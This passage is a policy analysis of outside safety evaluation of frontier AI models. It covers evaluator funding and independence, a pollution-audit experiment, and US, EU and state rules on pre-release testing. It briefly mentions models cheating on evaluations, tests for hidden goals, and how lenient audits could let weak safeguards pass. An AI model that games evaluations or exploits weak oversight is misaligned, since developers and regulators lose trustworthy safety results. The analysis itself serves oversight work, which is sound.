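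Apollo did something similar when it warned readers not to rely on its tests of Claude Opus 4.6. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may understate the limits of its tests, and readers may stop noticing a warning that appears in every report. A standard form would help with both problems. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template in which evaluators report their conflicts of interest, pay, level of access, testing time and computing power. If every evaluator used the same template, a missing answer or an unusually short testing period would stand out.

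Some findings are too sensitive to publish, so the AI Evaluator Forum letter also asks for "prompt and unfiltered" contact with company boards. Transluce has a version of this at OpenAI, where it can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee. Going to a board relieves the pressure on the managers closest to the launch, whose success may depend on the date. This works only if the directors hear about the problem before release and can postpone it. Directors also worry about losing to rivals, and a committee that always sided with management would add to the record of the launch decision without changing it.

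### Who should pay

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." An evaluator paid by a developer has a reason to please that developer, but the work doesn't happen if nobody pays for it. Developers, philanthropists and governments each fund some evaluators.

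METR relies on donations and refuses payment for its assessments, including its work at OpenAI. It also refuses donations from the companies whose models it evaluates and from their employees. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. These companies therefore can't threaten METR's income, which makes it easier for METR to publish criticism, such as its comment on Anthropic's August risk report.

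METR still has ties to AI developers even though it refuses their fees. Its staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and those three companies and Meta let it use their models for free. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's links with people and investors close to Anthropic. El Destape also reports that some major donors to METR have ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Donors with a strong view about AI could influence which questions an evaluator asks, even if they never see a draft. Most other evaluators would also find METR's policy hard to copy, because few could raise $71 million.

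METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Frontier developers want the same researchers and can offer them shares in very valuable companies. Competition between developers may therefore weaken outside evaluation by making researchers harder to hire, even if every developer gives evaluators generous access.

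Accenture, by contrast, has many more staff than any non-profit evaluator and long experience of handling clients' secrets. Anthropic is one of its many customers, so losing Anthropic's business would hurt it less than losing a major client would hurt a small firm. But Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools, so it would lose money if a damaging report made them harder to sell. The open letter's conditions would exclude Accenture if its business from promoting those tools is significant.

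*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, ignored signs of fraud while also earning millions from Enron in consulting fees. In 2002 the United States banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. Anthropic and Accenture could follow the same principle by having Accenture give up either the evaluation or the promotion. Publishing what Accenture earns from each would be a weaker remedy, but it would let outsiders judge the size of the conflict.

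Under the Code's own test of independence, an outside evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must be free to reach its own conclusions. This test is more likely to exclude an evaluator that can't survive without a developer than one that earns good money from it. Oddly, Accenture might pass the financial part because it is so large, while a small non-profit that needs free model use to do its work might have trouble with the operational part.

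Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in July 2025, the leading companies were spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. Assessors would work with a company only for a set period, and they could report interference through a protected channel.

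The fund would need to be fast. The AI Safety Fund, which Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding, took 11 months to announce its second round of grantees. An evaluator with four weeks to test a model can't wait that long, so the new fund would have to keep assessors on permanent retainers. Rotating assessors has a drawback too, because an assessor new to the company wouldn't have tested its earlier models and so couldn't compare the new one with them. Developers might also object to giving access to assessors they hadn't chosen.

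### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A field experiment in India provides the best evidence that payment affects what auditors report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, and *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) cites it. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

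The economists worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years. They randomly picked 233 plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams later repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements at the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

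Random back-checks work even though most readings go unchecked. If each reading has a 20% chance of being measured again, an auditor who falsifies five readings has a 67% chance of having at least one of them checked. With ten, the chance is 89%.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The same firms reported more honestly under the new rules than when a plant was paying them, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

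Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved. This was a modest reduction compared with how widely pollution varies between plants. The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

#### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat result about incentives probably applies to AI evaluators that depend on fees. If a company chooses its evaluator, pays the bill and decides whether to invite it back, the evaluator has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors had. A central fund would take the payment and the choice away from the company. The scale of the problem may be very different, though, because many auditors in Gujarat were inventing figures and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. A lenient AI evaluator is more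 likely to choose easy tests or write a mild summary, which would be hard to detect with a back-check.

Checking an evaluator's results is generally harder for AI than for a chimney, where two competent teams should get similar readings. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how it counted cheating, and neither was a mistake. A second evaluator could still rerun a sample of the same tests to check that the first reported its results correctly, but the developer would have to keep the tested checkpoint available and give the second evaluator equal access.

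Random assignment requires many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but only a few organisations can test whether a model would help somebody make a virus or has hidden goals, and each has its own methods. A fund could choose at random between two or three of them, but this would add little protection.

Central payment is the Gujarat reform that applies best to AI, but it solves only part of the problem. METR already takes no money from developers and still needs their permission to see an unreleased model. The plants in Gujarat could not refuse their auditors access, because the state required the audit. The state also received the report and could penalise the plant, and the plants that polluted most had good reason to clean up once the readings became accurate. A developer that dislikes an evaluator chosen by a fund can refuse it access unless a law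 or an agreement with other developers prohibits this.

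## Rules and agreements that apply to all rivals at once

A developer loses less by waiting for outside tests when its rivals have to wait too, as the worked example of an evaluation window showed. A rule or agreement that covers every rival could therefore protect outside evaluation better than a contract between one developer and one evaluator. Governments and companies have produced several such rules and agreements since 2024, but few would require developers to wait for outside tests.

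### Promises without penalties

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or release a model if the company couldn't keep the risks below limits it had set for itself.

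The commitments require very little outside access. Companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing risk, "if at all". A company could keep the second promise by reporting that nobody outside the company had tested its model. The commitments set no minimum testing time and no penalty, and several signatories missed the deadline for their frameworks without any formal consequence. The easy terms probably helped attract so many companies, including one from China.

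In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, according to Newsday (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Fear of foreign rivals may therefore have shortened the testing period by two months, though developers also had their own reasons to want a shorter wait.

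If every developer took part, a month would be close to the 20 business days suggested in the EU's Code of Practice. But the government has kept the framework for these reviews confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump in September to publish it. Secrecy especially weakens a scheme like this, because developers are more willing to wait when they can see that their competitors are waiting too.

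On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

The outside assessor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so a weak filter would pass if it worked as its designers intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or testing method. The accord's four layers also set no minimum testing time and do not require anyone to publish the assessor's findings.

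Nobody can enforce the Accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the terms as "police yourselves". That seems fair for now, but the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings could produce a common testing period. The text also doesn't rule out turning the four layers into law.

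### Four companies at the same time

METR has tried another way to treat rivals alike. Its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts could be published. METR then wrote one public report, which none of the four companies had a right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made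 minor edits for accuracy or added information in response to their comments.

A company loses less by cooperating with evaluators when its rivals do so at the same time. All four companies in METR's pilot gave up staff time in the same period, so none fell behind the others by taking part. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between them. This made the pilot safer for a company with poor safeguards, but it removed a reward for good safeguards, because customers can't favour the most careful developer without knowing which it is.

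The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions.

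Until it approved the use of its non-public information, a company could also withdraw without outsiders finding out. All four stayed, but if a future report covered only three, readers couldn't tell whether the fourth had withdrawn or never joined. METR could fix this by announcing the participants at the start, so that a company that withdrew would at least have to explain why.

The pilot avoided launch deadlines because METR chose the dates and no product had to wait for the result, but this also means that such a review can't delay a dangerous launch. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, at least six months after the first. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in between, so METR had to test that model separately.

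### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, but can use its own staff to do so.

The duty to bring in outsiders comes from the Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment before it goes on sale, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate against those who publish findings responsibly.

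Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the duties on outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign. It must still obey the EU's AI Act, but it can show compliance by other means, which needn't include an outside evaluation. The Act therefore applies to all the main rivals but doesn't require all of them to admit outside evaluators.

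Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can demand documents and require access to a model, including its source code, so that the Commission or independent experts it appoints can test the model. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

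Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit is $600 million. In the earlier example, a developer in a close race lost $5 million for each day of delay, so waiting 20 business days (28 calendar days) would cost it $140 million. A fine near the maximum would far exceed what the developer saved by skipping the wait. But skipping an outside evaluation isn't automatically a breach of the Act, even for a signatory. The company would lose the simplest way of showing compliance and would have to persuade the Commission that its own tests were good enough.

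A developer in a hurry can also launch in the United States first and in Europe a month later. It would lose some European sales but wouldn't have to let a rival get ahead everywhere.

### American states

The main state measures differ in whether they require anyone outside the company to examine its work:

| Measure | Main requirement | Does it require outside evaluation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers register, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No |
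| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers have an independent audit every year from 2028 | Yes |
| California's SB 813, a bill | In its original form, state-approved private bodies could certify models | Only for developers that want a certificate |
| California's AB 1405, a bill | AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct | No |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours. A first breach can cost $1 million, and later ones $3 million. California's SB 53, already in force, has similar disclosure rules. It requires large developers to publish how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they can report that none did.

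This kind of disclosure could still help outside evaluators, because customers and journalists can compare the large developers' answers to the same question. It would help more if developers had to say how many days evaluators had for testing and what type of access they got.

SB 813, as first proposed, would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer that expected lawsuits might have sought it even in a close race. But certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. AB 1405 addresses part of that problem by regulating auditors, though it wouldn't give them any new right to see a model.

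Illinois goes furthest because it requires developers to be audited, rather than letting them comply by disclosing that they had no audit. The audits are annual, so they needn't coincide with a launch.

### Bills in Congress

Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed national rules in the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives larger companies more duties, with revenue and spending counted over the previous three years:

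| Size | Who is covered | Outside scrutiny |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Must disclose how far outsiders helped to assess each new model |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Annual independent audit |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation, with a report at least every six months |

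The annual audit covers whether a company has followed its own framework. If the framework promises to ask each model 50 questions about making viruses, the auditor checks that the company asked them. In the continuing assessment, the licensed organisation has to judge whether 50 questions are enough, and whether the company's safeguards as a whole are adequate.

Both would have a right to the records, systems and staff they reasonably need. The company could make auditors read documents on its premises or restrict their notes, but it couldn't tie their pay to the result. The licensed organisation would send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. The company would have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the assessor would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough.

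The company would have to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, describing any redactions and the reasons for them. It could remove trade secrets, but officials could read the full text and review any redaction that looked too broad. METR could not appeal to officials in this way when Anthropic removed evidence from its review of the pace of research.

However, the bill doesn't require an outsider to test a new model before release. A developer could publish its report on launch day and state that no outsider had taken part. Officials could order an extra assessment after an accident or a major change, and the licensed organisation would also examine models that a company uses only internally. These rules would separate outside scrutiny from launches, as METR's pilot did, and so protect it from launch pressure, but they wouldn't guarantee SecureBio any time with the next model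 before its release.

A company that broke the rules on audits or assessments could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. A company just above the revenue threshold for the top group takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal about a fifth of its revenue. The fine would barely affect richer companies, which would probably worry more about a court order to comply. If an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), violating a suspension order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

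The bill would also stop states from making their own rules on auditing frontier developers. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, could override three state laws on frontier developers. FAI, a think tank, notes that this part of the draft drew substantial criticism. A single national rule would give all rivals the same duties, but Illinois could lose its audits before the federal system was working.

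That dispute may end differently in the next Congress. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Trahan is reworking the bill. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits and disclosure about AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

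A different bill, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would come closest to making every developer wait. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, and the fine for not complying is at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The minimum fine for four weeks would be $28 million, which wouldn't do much to deter a developer that would lose $140 million by waiting that long, unless the courts went well above the minimum. The government would also run the tests itself, so non-profit evaluators might gain nothing.

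### When an agreement to wait could be illegal

Developers could try to agree on a common waiting period without a new law, but competition law might stand in the way. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms.

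A company that decides alone to give evaluators a month hasn't made an agreement with its rivals. Publicly matching a rival's promise, as Sam Altman did in September, isn't necessarily an agreement either, though private discussions beforehand could make it look like one. The antitrust risk rises when companies promise each other to hold back their models. Felstead gives the example of a coordinated pause, in which every developer stops work on a type of model after one of them finds a dangerous ability. A court could see that as an agreement to restrict output, which is one of the main things the Sherman Act was meant to prevent.

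An agreement to wait for outside tests could be a defensible safety standard or a restraint on competition, depending on its terms. If each developer promised evaluators 20 business days but chose its own launch date, the agreement would probably be easier to defend, because developers could start tests early and still compete on timing. If they agreed that nobody would release until all the tests were finished, or told each other their launch dates, they would limit competition much more directly.

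A safety motive might not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Developers who defended a joint pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would do better to show that testing improves the product or gives customers information they can't get otherwise.

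Courts might uphold most safety agreements, but legal uncertainty can still deter companies from making them. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. METR's four-company assessment carried less legal risk because the companies did not promise to delay anything.

Felstead proposes several remedies, including an amendment to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act already ensures that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so he suggests that Congress add a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable restrictions linked to a specific danger. Of his proposals, this one would help most with a joint delay. Another, modelled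 on an exemption for cybersecurity, would protect companies that share information about dangerous models, but it wouldn't clearly protect an agreement to postpone a release.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidance on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024, so companies have less guidance on what antitrust law allows. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they start. A favourable answer would reassure them, though it wouldn't stop a customer from suing. Developers wouldn't need an agreement if a law required all of them to wait.

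### Objections to compulsory evaluation

Companies could meet a legal requirement without becoming any safer. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), based mainly on the EU's Code, is a sample document for an imaginary developer, with placeholder sections. It is useful to a company starting from nothing, but a less serious company could fill in the placeholders, keep its own modest promises and pass an audit. Companies might also stop at the legal minimum. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR better access than any law required, and a manager who wanted to reduce that access could point to a rule that required less.

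The FRONTIER Act includes some protection against this kind of box-ticking. It requires minimum standards for frameworks. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the failure and recommended suitable fixes. Officials could also order a new assessment to check an earlier one, much like the repeat measurements in the Gujarat pollution experiment. But the developer would still choose its assessor, an arrangement that the Gujarat reform ended.

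Another weakness of the bill is that it counts a developer's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor who expected a model to cure several diseases could accept a very large danger. Licensed assessors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct. A small non-profit might not dare to do the work without that immunity, but the immunity also removes one reason to be careful.

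There may also be too few qualified evaluators to carry out compulsory assessments. The AI Evaluator Forum has only eight founding members, and some of them specialise in one kind of risk. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed organisation hire specialists for parts of the work and require a yearly report to Congress on the supply of assessors. Its assessment requirement for the largest developers would take effect no earlier than a year after the government first licensed an organisation able to take on a client. This would spare developers a requirement they couldn't meet, but the requirement would never take effect if the government licensed nobody.

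Licensing could also shrink the supply of evaluators. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and officials could interpret that to exclude an evaluator that uses developers' models for free or employs many of the developers' former staff. But a guaranteed market would give people a reason to train as evaluators, which occasional invitations from developers don't. The shortage is therefore a better argument for phasing in a requirement than for never having one.

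The cost to small companies is easier to deal with. Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, argues that it covers only a handful of developers and leaves start-ups alone (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). He is right about the audits, though a start-up that trained a big enough model would still have to publish reports. The smallest company that needed an audit would be spending an average of at least $333 million a year on AI development, so an audit costing $2 million a year would add at most 0.6% to that spending. The thresholds may exempt too many companies, because a company has to exceed both the revenue and the spending figures. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would be exempt from both the audit and the continuing assessment.

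Competition from abroad is a harder problem. If American developers have to wait a month and Chinese ones don't, the Chinese companies gain a month each time. The EU's approach reduces this problem because foreign companies have to follow the same rules to sell there. The FRONTIER Act also covers companies in foreign commerce, but an American court would struggle to punish a company that has no American office and puts its model online for anyone to download. Zhipu's signature in Seoul shows that a Chinese developer will accept some shared commitments, but those carried no penalty for breaking them.

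Some rules give foreign rivals more of an advantage than others. An annual audit takes staff time but doesn't postpone a release, so it gives them little advantage. A compulsory month of testing could matter if domestic developers lead by only a few weeks, but would matter much less if they lead by a year. Lawmakers could require the wait only for models clearly more capable than any already available, including foreign ones. Outside evaluators also need the time most for those models, because their existing tests are least likely to be adequate for them.
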